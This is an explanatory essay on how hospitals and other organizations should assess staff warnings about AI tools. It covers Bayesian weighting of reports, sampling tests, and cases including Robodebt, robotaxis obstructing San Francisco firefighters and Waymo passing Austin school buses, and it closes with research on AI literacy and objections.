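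Payroll records alone wouldn't show why a nurse worked the six shifts in a row. HCA's app also lets nurses pick up extra shifts, so the run could come from Timpani's original schedule, a manager's later change or the nurse's own choice. The complaint is also a safety claim if tired nurses make more mistakes, and that more serious possibility should determine how soon someone checks it.

The safety claims are harder to settle, because an understaffed shift can have several causes. If a hospital enters a target of four nurses where it used to have five, Timpani may work perfectly and still schedule too few. Nurses may also call in sick after it has produced a good schedule. National Nurses United's *Port Charlotte nurses to hold protest for patient safety following patient deaths* (2026) reports that nurses at an HCA hospital in Florida blame several deaths on short staffing and other practices.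 Even if they are right, HCA's staffing policy could be the cause, with or without Timpani. HCA introduced the software in waves, so an investigator could compare hospitals that had it early with those still waiting, and look at staffing targets as well as schedules.

Cardinal & Pine's article also includes a second-hand claim. Rebecca Speas, a cardiac nurse at Mission Hospital in North Carolina, said Timpani often recommends "a skeleton crew" and doesn't take account of nurses' specialized training. But according to a hospital spokesperson, Mission doesn't use Timpani. It uses a separate application, HCA Inspire. National Nurses United's *Union nurses to protest Palantir and HCA collaboration at Frist Gala* (2026) treats the two as the same product, and according to HCA's magazine, Timpani's mobile version sits inside the Inspire app. That could explain why Speas's colleagues see the name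 Timpani in update and error messages. An intake officer should record those messages as first-hand and the skeleton crews as something she has heard, then find nurses at other hospitals who saw such schedules themselves.

HCA's reply needs checking too. National Nurses United says Timpani moves staffing decisions from local managers to a central office in Nashville, but HCA's magazine describes a director in Tennessee who answered early questions about machine errors by promising to review the schedules herself. An investigator would need to know who has permission to change a schedule at each hospital, how often they do it and how long a nurse waits for a correction. Managers might have formal authority over schedules but rarely use it. A low rate of changes could mean either that the schedules are good or that managers have no time to fix them.

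The claim that HCA aims to cut staffing is about motive. Staffing records can show whether the number of nurses per patient fell after Timpani arrived, but not whether HCA intended it. Similarly, an HCA executive said in Fierce Healthcare's *How AI is already playing a role* that rolling out its scheduling tool had taught the company how hard it is to "change behavior on the ground". That may well be true, but it isn't evidence of whether the schedules were any good.

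Many of the protesters also object to Palantir's work for immigration enforcement, so they would have a reason to want Timpani gone even if it scheduled everyone perfectly. That is a good reason to check their staffing claims against records, but not to ignore them. Wells and Park would consider even this too narrow. They argue that asking whether an AI tool works is not enough, because it also changes who has power at work. HCA would still have to answer that objection about power if every schedule were sound.

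### What one report is worth

An organization with several claims to check has to rank them by how likely each is to be true and how much harm ignoring it could cause. To use invented numbers, the hypothetical hospital thinks, before anyone complains, that there is a 5% chance its triage tool has a serious defect. If the tool has one, a nurse who uses it for a month has a 60% chance of reporting a problem. If it doesn't, she still has a 15% chance of reporting one, because she may think a correct patient ranking is wrong.

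Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, gives the chance of a defect after she makes a report:

(0.05 × 0.60) / (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.15) ≈ 0.17

To see why, suppose 2,000 hospitals have such a tool. It is defective in 100 of them, and 60 of those get a report. It is sound in the other 1,900, but 285 of those also get a report. Of the 345 reports, 60, or about 17%, are about a defective tool.

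Odds make further reports easier to account for. A probability of 5% is odds of 1 to 19. A report is four times as likely if there is a defect (60% against 15%), so the first report multiplies the odds by four, to 4 to 19. A second, independent report raises them to 16 to 19, which is a probability of about 46%.

This method can also account for motive. Suppose a nurse who wants the tool removed would complain 80% of the time if it were defective and 40% of the time if it weren't. Her complaint only doubles the odds of a defect, raising the probability to about 10%. A nurse who campaigned for the tool might report a defect only 30% of the time when there is one, but raise a false alarm just 2% of the time. Her report would raise the probability to about 44%.

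### Independent reports and copies

Two reports are independent if, once we know whether the tool is defective, receiving the first doesn't change how likely we are to receive the second. Reports from nurses on different shifts who haven't talked to each other are nearly independent. A colleague who simply forwards the first nurse's message would have done so whether or not the tool had a defect, so her copy multiplies the odds of a defect by one, and the probability stays at 17%.

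Most real cases are somewhere in between. A second nurse who hears about the problem at the change of shift will look out for it, so she is more likely to report something whether or not there is a defect. If her chances of reporting become 80% with a defect and 50% without one, her report multiplies the odds of a defect by 1.6 and raises its probability from 17% to about 25%.

The Timpani complaints show how easily repeated reports can look like separate evidence. El Financiero and 格隆汇 both mention six shifts in a row, but they were both reporting on the AI Now research, so they count as one source. 1199SEIU's text messages are more independent because they come from another union's members, although people in both unions may have read the same news stories.

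Intake officers should therefore ask everyone, "What did you see yourself?", and count separate events instead of names. A petition with 200 signatures may describe a single bad night. It is good evidence of how staff feel, but only one report of a possible defect in the tool.

Colleagues who report nothing also count as evidence. If two nurses have each used the tool for a month and only one has reported a problem, the probability is about 9%. If the hospital doesn't yet know what the second nurse would say, the probability is about 17%, so it is worth asking her.

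### When to investigate and when to pause

Whether 17% is enough to act on depends on the costs. In the invented case, investigating costs $10,000, pausing the tool costs $100,000, and an undetected serious defect costs $500,000. Investigating is worthwhile if the probability of a defect times $500,000 is more than $10,000, which means a probability above 2%. By the same reasoning, pausing is worthwhile above 20%, so 17% justifies an investigation but not a pause.

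| Evidence (invented figures) | Probability of a defect | Expected loss from doing nothing | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| One nurse, no report | 2.4% | $12,000 | Investigate, just |
| Nothing known yet | 5% | $25,000 | Investigate |
| One report, or one report and a copy | 17% | $87,000 | Investigate |
| Two independent reports | 46% | $229,000 | Pause and investigate |

After one report, the tool is still probably fine, but the hospital should check it anyway. At these prices, it should have done so before anyone complained, because 5% is already above the threshold. Reports then mostly help it decide what to check first and whether to keep using the tool in the meantime.

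The same calculation works for the nurse's other claims. Suppose it is 80% likely that the department is a nurse short, and ignoring this would cost $40,000. The expected loss is $32,000, which is less than for the claim about the tool, so the tool claim should come first even though it is much less likely to be true. But checking the rotas might take only an hour, and someone else could do it the same day.

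The 20% threshold comes from comparing a pause with doing nothing, which is a little misleading because the hospital can also investigate while the tool keeps running. If the investigation takes two days, a pause prevents only the harm that a defect would do in those two days. That might be far less than $500,000, which would raise the threshold for pausing. The hospital may also have a cheaper option than a full pause, such as having a nurse check the tool's ranking of every older patient who has had a fall.

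### How much silence tells you

With the original numbers, a month without a report lowers the probability of a defect from 5% to about 2.4%. In a hospital where nurses are afraid to speak or think nobody will listen, each might have a 20% chance of reporting a problem if there is a defect and a 5% chance if there isn't. Silence there would lower the probability only to about 4.2%, because most nurses would have said nothing whether or not there was a defect.

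A report is equally strong evidence of a defect in both hospitals, because in each it is four times as likely with a defect as without one. A manager in the quiet hospital should take a report just as seriously, but should be much less reassured by a lack of reports.

If an investigation always finds the defect, as assumed in the earlier figures, both hospitals should investigate even if nobody reports anything. If it finds the defect only half the time, its benefit is halved and the threshold doubles to 4%. The hospital where people speak freely could then reasonably decide not to investigate after a month without reports, but the other hospital should still investigate.

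At HCA, too, a lack of public complaints from hospitals without a union would be weak evidence that their schedules are fine. National Nurses United's affiliate represents nurses at 19 HCA hospitals, while Timpani is used in more than 130.

### Where the calculation goes wrong

The most obvious weakness is that the hospital has to guess the inputs. If the original chance of a defect was 1% instead of 5%, two independent reports would raise it to only about 14%, which is too low for a pause. If nurses raise false alarms 30% of the time instead of 15%, two reports would raise the chance of a defect to about 17%, which is also too low. A single report would still justify an investigation in either case, with the chance at about 4% and 10% respectively. The hospital can therefore be fairly confident in its decision to investigate but should be much less confident about whether to pause.

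The hospital can replace some of its guesses with data as it investigates more reports. If investigators confirm 12 of the first 60 reports about AI tools, then 20% is a reasonable starting estimate for the next one, and the hospital doesn't need to guess how often nurses speak up. This works only if the hospital investigated a fair sample. If it picked the reports that looked most convincing, 20% will be too high for the rest.

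Counting linked reports as independent makes them look more persuasive than they are. Five independent reports would raise the probability from 5% to about 98%, but five nurses who share a group chat could all be repeating a single misunderstanding. When the officer can't tell whether reports are linked, it is safer to calculate the probability both as if they were linked and as if they were independent, and to find out more only if the two results would lead to different actions.

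Putting a price on harm is also difficult because it treats a patient's death and a lost day off as different amounts of the same thing. Many people will reject that or disagree about the amounts. A hospital can use broad severity levels instead of dollars, but it will still be deciding how many minor harms matter as much as one serious one.

When a defect is unlikely but could be catastrophic, it can be worth pausing after one report instead of waiting for a second, as is usually advised. Suppose a defect could shut down the triage system across every hospital in a region during a major emergency, at a cost of $50 million. If a pause costs $100,000, it is worthwhile when the probability of the defect is above 0.2%. If one report raises that probability from 0.1% to about 0.4%, the hospital should pause, even though the defect probably doesn't exist.

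Taken too far, this would let anyone stop any system by describing a terrible enough disaster. Nobody can reliably tell a 0.1% chance from a 0.01% chance, and at 0.01% the same report would not justify a pause. It helps to ask whether the reporter saw something that would be surprising in a sound system, such as the same error on two sites at once. The decision to pause also has to account for harm to any patients the tool would have helped.

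## Testing a warning and deciding what to do

The nurse in the hypothetical emergency department claims that the triage tool ranks older people too low after a fall, and the hospital has decided to check. The investigator needs a test that could prove the claim wrong, because asking her colleagues whether they agree would mostly collect more opinions.

### Tests a deployer can run

| Test | Suits a claim that | Can't show |
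|---|---|---|
| Check the input data | The tool lacks information or has it wrong | Whether the tool uses correct data well |
| Replay logged cases | The tool got a particular case wrong | What the right answer was |
| Blind expert review | Staff were right to override the tool | Mistakes that the experts share with the tool |
| Silent running | A new or repaired tool is inaccurate | Whether the tool fits the work |
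| Compare sites or groups | The tool fails in some places or for some patients | Why it fails there |

Checking the input data usually takes the least work, so it should come first. The investigator compares what the tool received with the original records in perhaps 50 cases. In Allegheny County, this could have exposed the database queries that wrongly returned zero. At the hospital, it might reveal that the triage form has no box for blood thinners.

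The investigator replays a case by feeding the saved data into the same version of the software and checking whether it ranks the man low again. She can then change one detail at a time. If his ranking rises when she changes his age from 82 to 45, the developer needs to explain why. Chatbots and some other AI systems can give a different answer each time, so one replay without a fault proves little. If a fault appears in one run out of ten, she needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

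In a blind review, two experienced triage nurses separately rank a set of patients using only what staff knew when each patient arrived. They don't see the tool's ranking or whether anyone overrode it. They also don't see what happened to the patient, because a patient who later died tends to look urgent in hindsight. The set should mix overridden cases with others, since overrides include only the errors that somebody noticed. How often the reviewers disagree with each other also matters, because if they differ on a quarter of patients, a tool that differs from each of them on a quarter may be no worse than another nurse.

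In silent running, which developers often call shadow mode, the tool processes live cases but staff don't see its output. In past records, a correct alert can look false if a nurse acted on it and the patient recovered. Silent running avoids this problem because staff don't act on the alerts. Someone still has to watch the hidden output in case it suggests that a patient is in immediate danger. Silent running also can't show whether the tool disrupts work, because nobody is using it.

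Comparing results by site or patient group can find failures that nobody reported, but it also produces flukes. If the investigator compares 20 groups and each has a 5% chance of looking bad by accident, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. She should start with the group named in the warning and check any other apparent failure against new cases.

People who object to a tool can help design the test. An article in MIT Sloan Management Review describes a team at Duke Health, a US hospital system, that wanted to replace a rule-based sepsis tool with an AI one and asked the old tool's developers to help design an experiment on the new one. The article warns that users will pick the hardest parts of their work to test. Testing hard cases is a good way to find failures but a poor way to estimate how common they are, so the hospital should also test a random sample of cases.

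### How many cases to check

Suppose staff say that the tool ranks one in 20 older patients dangerously low after a fall. If they are right, the chance that a random sample of 60 such patients contains no misses is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. The chance of at least one miss is therefore

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

The same reasoning gives the sample needed for other claims.

| Staff say the tool misses | Cases needed for a 95% chance of at least one miss |
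|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 14 |
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 20 | 59 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |

The sample must include only cases that the warning is about. To test a claim that an alarm misses one in 20 patients with sepsis, an investigator needs a sample of patients who had sepsis. At the University of Michigan's hospital, about 7% of stays involved sepsis, so an investigator there would have to review about 860 random stays to find 60 with sepsis.

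The reviewers also have to recognize the misses in the sample. If they spot only 70% of misses, they have an 88% chance of finding at least one in a sample of 60 cases, and they would need 85 cases to bring that chance back to 95%.

If the 60 cases contain no misses, the staff's estimate is probably too high. Three misses would match the staff's prediction exactly, but would also be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 14%. A sample of 60 is large enough to detect a common fault but too small to measure its rate precisely.

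When a test finds no failures in *n* cases, Li and Zhao's formula puts the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at roughly 3/*n*. After 300 cases without a failure, the limit is about 1%, which could still mean 500 patients a year in a department that sees 50,000.

### How a good average can hide a serious failure

Suppose that people on blood thinners who have had a fall make up 5% of the department's patients. The tool ranks 20% of them too low, but makes the same mistake with only 1% of everyone else. Its overall error rate is

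0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.01 ≈ 0.02

The developer could honestly advertise the tool as right 98% of the time. A random sample of 60 patients would include about three from the group at risk and would have only a 45% chance of containing an error affecting that group. But a sample of 14 patients drawn entirely from that group would have a 96% chance of containing one. A nurse who can say which patients the tool fails therefore saves the hospital a lot of checking, even if she can't say how often it fails them.

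### Who should investigate

The developer usually understands the software best and may be the only one able to replay a case. But both the developer and the executive who championed the tool have an interest in finding it sound. Both should take part, but neither should choose the sample, define what counts as an error or edit the findings.

At the hospital, someone from the safety department could lead the test, with a data analyst and a triage nurse from another site. Before they see any results, they should write down which decision each result would lead to. Otherwise it is easy to excuse a bad result.

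The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) works in roughly this way. In the investigation described in its *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the robotaxi company Waymo and the school district that complained about its cars are both parties, but the board determines the probable cause.

Outsiders also need to see how a system works. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), an Australian public inquiry, recommended making the rules and algorithms behind automated government decisions available so that independent experts can examine them. It also asked the government to consider a body with the power to audit such systems.

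### Robodebt

Robodebt was an automated system for recovering supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. It used a simple calculation instead of machine learning, and ran from July 2015 to November 2019, according to *Part A*, the Australian Public Service Commission's account of a later inquiry into officials' conduct. The Canberra Times explains that the government compared the income people had reported with averaged annual pay data from the tax office, and that people had to prove any resulting debt was wrong.

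For example, a woman might earn $26,000 in the first half of the year, then lose her job and claim benefits. Averaged over the year's 26 fortnights, her pay is $1,000 a fortnight. The calculation therefore shows her earning $1,000 in fortnights when she earned nothing, so she appears to owe money.

Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, warned that the government was "stealing" from vulnerable people through the robodebt scheme. In February 2017 she emailed Kathryn Campbell, the head of her department, worried that Campbell was being misled. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* quotes her describing "a very dramatic change" in how staff assessed income and calculated debts. Anyone could have checked her description by comparing the instructions staff followed before and after the change. Taylor retired a few months later, and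 the scheme ran for more than two more years.

In *More Robodebt frontline staff accounts posted ahead of Royal Commission's final report* (Johnson, 2023), anonymous staff go further and say that they and their bosses knew the debt recovery was illegal. These submissions are weaker evidence than Taylor's email because the staff made them years later, when the scheme was already notorious.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that income averaging, as the department used it, was inaccurate and did not comply with the rules on income. The public service inquiry then found that Campbell had committed 12 breaches. These included failing to seek legal advice and failing to respond adequately to whistleblowers (The New Daily, 2024). According to AAP, intimidating leaders had created a culture in which employees felt unable to raise issues and criticism often looked like an attempt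 to delay government policy.

The scheme took more than $750 million from almost 400,000 people. In 2020 the government agreed to pay $1.8 billion in repayments and compensation. Even if averaging had produced a wrong debt for only one person in 20, checking 60 recipients with complete payslips would probably have revealed the problem much earlier. That check could not have shown whether the method was legal, which was a question for a lawyer.

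In February 2017, Data61, part of Australia's national science agency, began an independent test of the accuracy of the tax data, to be set out in a report. The Royal Commission considered the report of limited use because the data given to Data61 contained an accidental error. Independent investigators should therefore check their input data too, preferably by drawing some records themselves.

The Royal Commission recommended "genuine and receptive consultation with frontline staff" on new programs, and a process for managers to review and respond to staff feedback. It also wanted senior executives to spend some time serving the public. Many officials seem to have heard little about these recommendations from their leaders. ANU's *Making sense of Robodebt's failures is key to cultural reform* reports that a quarter of Australian public servants received no communication from their agency's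 head about Robodebt in the six months after the commission's report.

### Robotaxis and firefighters in San Francisco

When driverless taxis began getting in the way of San Francisco's firefighters, the firefighters reported the incidents on a form for unusual occurrences. By June 2023 they had filed so many reports that the fire department renamed them "Autonomous Vehicle Incident", according to Mission Local (2023).

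Fire chief Jeanine Nicholson told regulators on August 7 that her staff had filed 55 written reports. According to the City and County of San Francisco's *San Francisco's Application to Rehear Resolution TL-19145* (2023), an appeal against the expansion of one company's service, the reports described cars that had blocked fire stations and fire engines, driven into emergency scenes, and hit or nearly hit firefighters or their equipment. The city had also logged almost 600 incidents of all kinds on its streets between June 2022 and June 2023.

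These reports were hard to turn into a rate. Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues (2023), in *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders*, complained that Cruise and Waymo did not disclose how often their cars stopped unexpectedly or impeded first responders. At the August hearing, Cruise finally reported 177 "vehicle retrieval events", which took an average of 14 minutes to resolve. This count left out cars that had blocked a street and then moved without a retrieval team.

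Cruise's chief executive later played down a "15-minute traffic delay" compared with the benefits of the service. Nicholson had already pointed out that a fire can double in size in one minute. They were measuring harm differently, and a crash rate wouldn't have settled the argument because a car can block a fire engine without hitting it.

Waymo said it had trained more than 900 of the city's police and firefighters, but the city replied that the training did not address current problems.

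The state's utilities regulator approved Cruise's expansion without conditions, over the city's objections. On August 17 a Cruise car collided with a fire department vehicle on its way to an emergency. The next day the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) asked Cruise to halve its San Francisco fleet, The San Francisco Standard (2023) reports. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24 because, according to KQED, a pedestrian had been seriously injured on October 2 and Cruise had not disclosed the full details.

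So the firefighters' reports did not lead directly to the suspension. The October crash doesn't prove that they were right either, since they had mostly described a different kind of harm. Rules that California adopted in 2026 are better evidence for their warnings. The rules require companies to answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Emergency officials can also order companies to clear an area, and the companies then have two minutes to direct their cars out of it, according to the Miami Herald. The city had asked in 2023 for faster communication and exclusion zones around emergencies.

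### Robotaxis and school buses in Austin

The school district's police in Austin, Texas, reviewed video from school buses' stop arms, the signs that swing out while children get on or off, and found that Waymo's cars were illegally passing the stopped buses. The bus drivers had not reported any of this, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The drivers may have missed the violations because they were watching the children.

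Waymo explained the problem in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid holding up buses. After a software release dated August 20, 2025, a car that had stopped for a school bus could drive on because its software wrongly classified it as blocking the bus. Waymo's own monitoring recorded the first known case on September 22. The company decided on a fix on October 30 and installed it in all affected cars between November 5 and November 17.

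Austin ISD's letter of November 20, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), reports 19 violations since the start of the school year. Five came after Waymo wrote on November 5 that the updates were in place. In one, a student was still in the road. Some of the five may have involved cars that had not yet received the fix. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating during the hours when children travel to and from school.

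Waymo refused, and Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed its updated cars now did better than human drivers around school buses. Waymo recalled the software in December, formally declaring a fault it had already tried to fix.

On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. The NTSB's account shows that the same failure can have more than one cause, because repairing the software's reasoning about buses could not stop a person from giving it a wrong answer.

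The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that the district had issued 25 tickets by March. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the fix. NHTSA has not yet reached a finding. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes Waymo's reply that it had received no citations since March, but schools were closed for part of that time.

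### What the crash data add

Waymo has a serious argument for continuing to drive. In FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, the company cites 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human benchmarks. If that is right, a pause could put some passengers into more dangerous cars. Human drivers also pass school buses illegally. Five other vehicles passed the same bus on January 12, and the district records a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, according to School Transportation News.

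Some comparisons favour the company less than they seem to. The Texas Tribune notes that the county around Austin had 15,872 crashes in 2024, while the city recorded two involving a self-driving car. Human drivers far outnumbered self-driving cars, so the comparison needs the miles each group drove. Similarly, Waymo's 25 passes of stopped buses and the 7,000 by everyone can't show who is worse around buses unless someone also counts how often each encountered one.

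The cars could also have an excellent crash rate despite the school bus fault. They spend a tiny share of their miles near stopped school buses, so even dangerous behaviour there would barely change the average. The fact that no child was hit is also weak evidence of safety. If we treat the 25 ticketed passes as independent, the formula for zero failures can't rule out a collision risk of up to about 11% per pass. The true risk is probably much lower, because the cars could still detect pedestrians, but 25 passes without a collision aren't enough to show it.

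Waymo could have accepted a narrower restriction than the district wanted, such as avoiding streets with bus stops when buses use them, and kept most of the benefit of its service. It has accepted restrictions for other faults. According to NHTSA (2026), when Waymo's cars drove into standing water, the company tightened its weather limits while it worked on a repair, and it restricted freeway driving after cars entered closed construction zones.

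### A hospital tool that doctors rejected

Some warnings are about the work around a tool, and accuracy tests will miss them. At Duke, the leaders of an intensive care unit wanted an AI tool to identify heart attack patients who didn't need intensive care. A team spent a year building it, but the launch failed within three weeks. One emergency doctor said, "We don't need a tool to tell us how to do our job."

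The emergency doctors had specific complaints that someone could have checked, even though their objection sounds like pure resistance. They had to enter data into a separate system during busy shifts, while most of the benefit went to the intensive care unit. Managers could also see whenever a doctor didn't follow the tool's recommendation. Timing a few doctors as they used the tool would have shown how much work it added.

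MIT Sloan Management Review describes what Duke's teams did differently with later tools. For a tool that identified low-risk patients with blood clots in the lungs, they first asked emergency clinicians what would help. The clinicians wanted a reliable way to book follow-up appointments, so the team worked on that. For a kidney disease tool, Duke created a job for a clinician who checked each alert before passing it to the patient's doctor. With the AI sepsis tool, doctors still made the final decisions about diagnosis, tests and drugs.

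The article mentions no relaunch of the heart attack tool. Its lessons come from 15 tools, and it focuses mostly on the ones that succeeded, so the lessons can't show how often the same steps fail. They are also about getting people to use a tool, so a hospital should still check whether patients do better.

### Choosing a response

| Decision | Evidence that supports it | What to tell the person who reported |
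|---|---|---|
| Pause | The expected harm exceeds the cost of stopping, and staff can work safely without the tool | When the pause starts and what would end it |
| Restrict | Failures are concentrated in one group, place or time | Which cases the tool will no longer handle |
| Repair | A replay or data check has found the cause | The cause, and how someone will test the fix |
| Change the workflow | The output is accurate, but staff lose time or can't act on it | What will change in their work, and when |
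| Train | The tool works as intended, and tests show that people misread it | What the tests found and what the training will cover |
| Reject with reasons | A test that could have found the fault did not | The method, the number of cases and how to challenge the result |

A hospital can combine these decisions, for example by restricting the tool until the developer repairs it. After a repair, the investigator should replay the cases that failed and then test new ones, since a developer can fix the known examples without fixing the fault. She should also keep counting how often the original failure occurs, whatever its cause.

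The hospital may confirm a fault and still keep the tool because patients would be worse off without it. It should tell the nurse this and publish its reasoning for her colleagues, rather than imply that she was mistaken.

An organization that rejects a warning should claim no more than its test showed. If a hospital finds no misses in 60 relevant cases, it can tell the nurse that the tool probably misses fewer than one in 20 such cases, but not that the tool is safe. It should also ask her whether she knows of a case that the sample would have left out.

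The hospital should reply to her within days, even if the investigation will take weeks, and its final answer should address each of her claims separately. If she reported anonymously, the hospital can post the answer on the web form. It might read: "We checked 60 older patients who came in after a fall. The tool ranked four of them too low, including the man you told us about. All four were on blood thinners, which the form doesn't record. From Monday, a nurse will rank patients on blood thinners without the tool. The developer is adding a box to the form, and we will test the change on these patients and 60 new ones before we rely on it. You were also right that night shifts have been a nurse short. The chief nurse will write to you about that by Friday."

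## When objections are treated as a lack of AI literacy

The nurse in the hypothetical hospital got an answer to each of her claims, but many people who object to an AI system get training instead. Waymo, for example, responded to San Francisco's complaints partly by pointing out how many police and firefighters it had trained.

Managers rarely spell out the reasoning behind such a reply, but it seems to have three premises:

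1. Staff object to an AI system because they don't understand AI.
2. Training gives them that understanding.
3. People who understand AI object to it less.

If all three premises are true, enough training should end most objections. It still might not make anyone safer, because the premises are about staff, not the system. A course could persuade every nurse in the department while the triage tool kept ranking patients on blood thinners too low.

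### The deficit model

The first premise is the deficit model, which comes from research on public attitudes to science. Surveys in the 1980s found that people in Europe and North America knew little textbook science. Scientists and governments were worried about growing public scepticism, and many decided that ignorance explained it. *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (Allum, Sturgis and colleagues, 2008) describes the model as the view that resistance to things like nuclear energy and microwave cooking comes from "ignorance, superstition and fear" and should fall sharply once people understand the science.

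Most people think that those who know more about AI want to use it more. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, asked four groups whether this was true, including LinkedIn users and business students, and between 64% and 74% of each group said yes. All 36 executives they surveyed at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at customers who knew more about AI.

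### Sheep farmers after Chernobyl

The best-known case against the deficit model involves sheep farming in Cumbria, in northern England. In May 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the hills there. The British government said at first that there was no danger, but on June 20 it banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the area, supposedly for three weeks.

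Nisbet (2026), in *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*, explains where the three weeks came from. The caesium in lambs' meat halves about every 12 days as they excrete it, and scientists believed that the soil would bind the remaining caesium before new grass could absorb it. Officials had found lamb with 1,500 becquerels of radioactivity per kilogram, against a limit of 1,000. If the scientists were right, such lamb would be under the limit in about a week. But the last UK restrictions did not end until 2012, after 26 years.

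The scientists had relied on research on clay soils, which bind caesium tightly. The Cumbrian hills are mostly acid peat, where caesium stays mobile, so the grass kept taking it up and the sheep kept eating the grass.

*Misunderstood misunderstanding* (Wynne, 1992) drew on long interviews with the farmers, who knew things about sheep that the scientists didn't. In one experiment, scientists spread bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, on fenced plots and tested the sheep inside. The farmers warned that sheep used to roaming the open hills would lose condition behind a fence and ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored them, then quietly gave up the experiment for the reason the farmers had given. Officials also advised farmers to keep lambs longer on the cleaner valley grass. The farmers knew there was too little of it, and one said it would "be reduced to a desert in days".

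Teaching the farmers more about radiation would not have prevented either mistake, and a course taught in the summer of 1986 would probably have included the wrong theory about the soil.

The farmers had a weaker case about where the caesium came from. Many suspected the nearby Sellafield nuclear complex. Scientists replied that the ratio between two forms of caesium was about two to one, as in fresh fallout from Chernobyl, while material from Sellafield would show about ten to one. They later admitted that only about half of the caesium came from Chernobyl. The rest came from sources including nuclear weapons tests and a 1957 fire at Sellafield. So the farmers were right to doubt the official account, but Sellafield was only part of the explanation. Some of their other beliefs contradicted each other, such as that officials had known the truth all along and that officials were too arrogant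 to notice their own ignorance.

When Wynne asked farmers why they doubted what scientists said about Sellafield, many talked about the secrecy after the 1957 fire. They were judging the new claim partly by the record of the people making it. A nurse whose hospital wrongly promised that its last computer system was safe may doubt the next promise for the same reason, and a lesson on machine learning won't change that record.

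Wynne's study is a single case, and an unusually embarrassing one for the experts. *Making systematic sense of public discontents with expert knowledge* notes that researchers favour cases in which experts and local people clash. Such cases can show that objectors sometimes know more than the experts, but not how often. *Woolly thinking in the field*, in Times Higher Education, reviews a book of studies modelled on Wynne's. The reviewer thought the studies mainly showed that local people had great difficulty understanding science and distrusted experts, and found this unsurprising.

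Letting farmers take part in the measurements seems to have helped in Cumbria. According to Nisbet, who worked on the problem in the 1990s, farmers assisted the monitoring teams and discussed what the numbers meant. They came to trust scientists from a local institute who were open about what they didn't know, though they still distrusted central government.

### Other reasons to avoid AI

Evidence from office work also counts against the first premise. For a field experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 remote workers in the United States to sort images with the help of AI recommendations. They could win a contract extension if an evaluator thought well of them. Workers followed the AI less and performed worse when the evaluator could see how much they relied on it. They feared that relying on it heavily would suggest a lack of confidence in their own judgement.

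These workers were avoiding useful advice, so a manager would have been right to want them to change. But their behaviour changed because their choices were visible, not because of how much they knew about AI, so a course on AI would not have removed the cause.

Some objectors know a great deal about the technology. *Why Are Employees Pushing Back on Workplace AI?* (Rumage, 2025) mentions a software engineer who warned that AI could expose sensitive data and was afraid of being called a Luddite. Press anecdotes like this can't show how common such objectors are, but an introductory AI course would be a poor response to this engineer's warning.

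### Whether knowledge reduces objections

Allum and colleagues tested the third premise for science in general. They combined 193 national surveys from 40 countries, spanning about 15 years from 1989. The surveys tested people's knowledge of science, with questions such as whether lasers work by focusing sound waves, and asked for their opinions of it. After adjusting for age, gender and education, they found that people whose knowledge was one standard deviation above average were, on average, 0.08 standard deviations more favourable towards science, roughly the difference between the 50th and 53rd percentiles.

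The effect varied by subject, from 0.14 for general knowledge and attitudes to science as a whole, to about zero for general knowledge and attitudes to genetically modified food, to slightly negative for environmental science. Knowledge of biology predicted views of modified food better than general knowledge did, which suggests that a course on a particular AI tool would do more to change staff views of that tool than a general course on AI.

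The relationship that the deficit model predicts, in which people who know more about science tend to view it more favourably, keeps appearing in surveys. Anyone who thinks the model is simply false has to explain this. When Allum and colleagues added 200 imaginary results of zero to allow for surveys they might have missed, the average correlation fell only to 0.05. Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis*, found a positive correlation in all but one of 144 countries.

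Still, an effect this small is of little use to a manager. Suppose 50 of 100 nurses dislike an AI tool, and a course raises everyone's knowledge by one standard deviation. Even if knowledge changes attitudes as much as the 0.14 figure suggests, about 44 nurses will still dislike the tool. This estimate is generous, because surveys can't show that knowledge causes the attitudes.

Learning more can also strengthen an objection. Allum and colleagues mention a British study in which people who knew more science were less favourable to morally contentious work such as human embryo research. In another study, high knowledge of agricultural biotechnology was associated with both very positive and very negative views of it.

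### People who know less about AI may like it more

People with lower AI literacy may even be more receptive to AI, meaning more inclined to use it or to have it do things for them. Tully and colleagues used data from 27 countries and then ran six further studies, and they found this pattern in most of them.

| Study | Who took part | What counted as receptivity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 countries | Agreeing, for example, that AI products make life easier | Higher where AI literacy was lower |
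| 2 | 234 undergraduates | Willingness to use a chatbot for written assignments | Higher with lower literacy |
| 3 | 401 people online | Use of five kinds of AI tool in the past six months | Higher with lower literacy |
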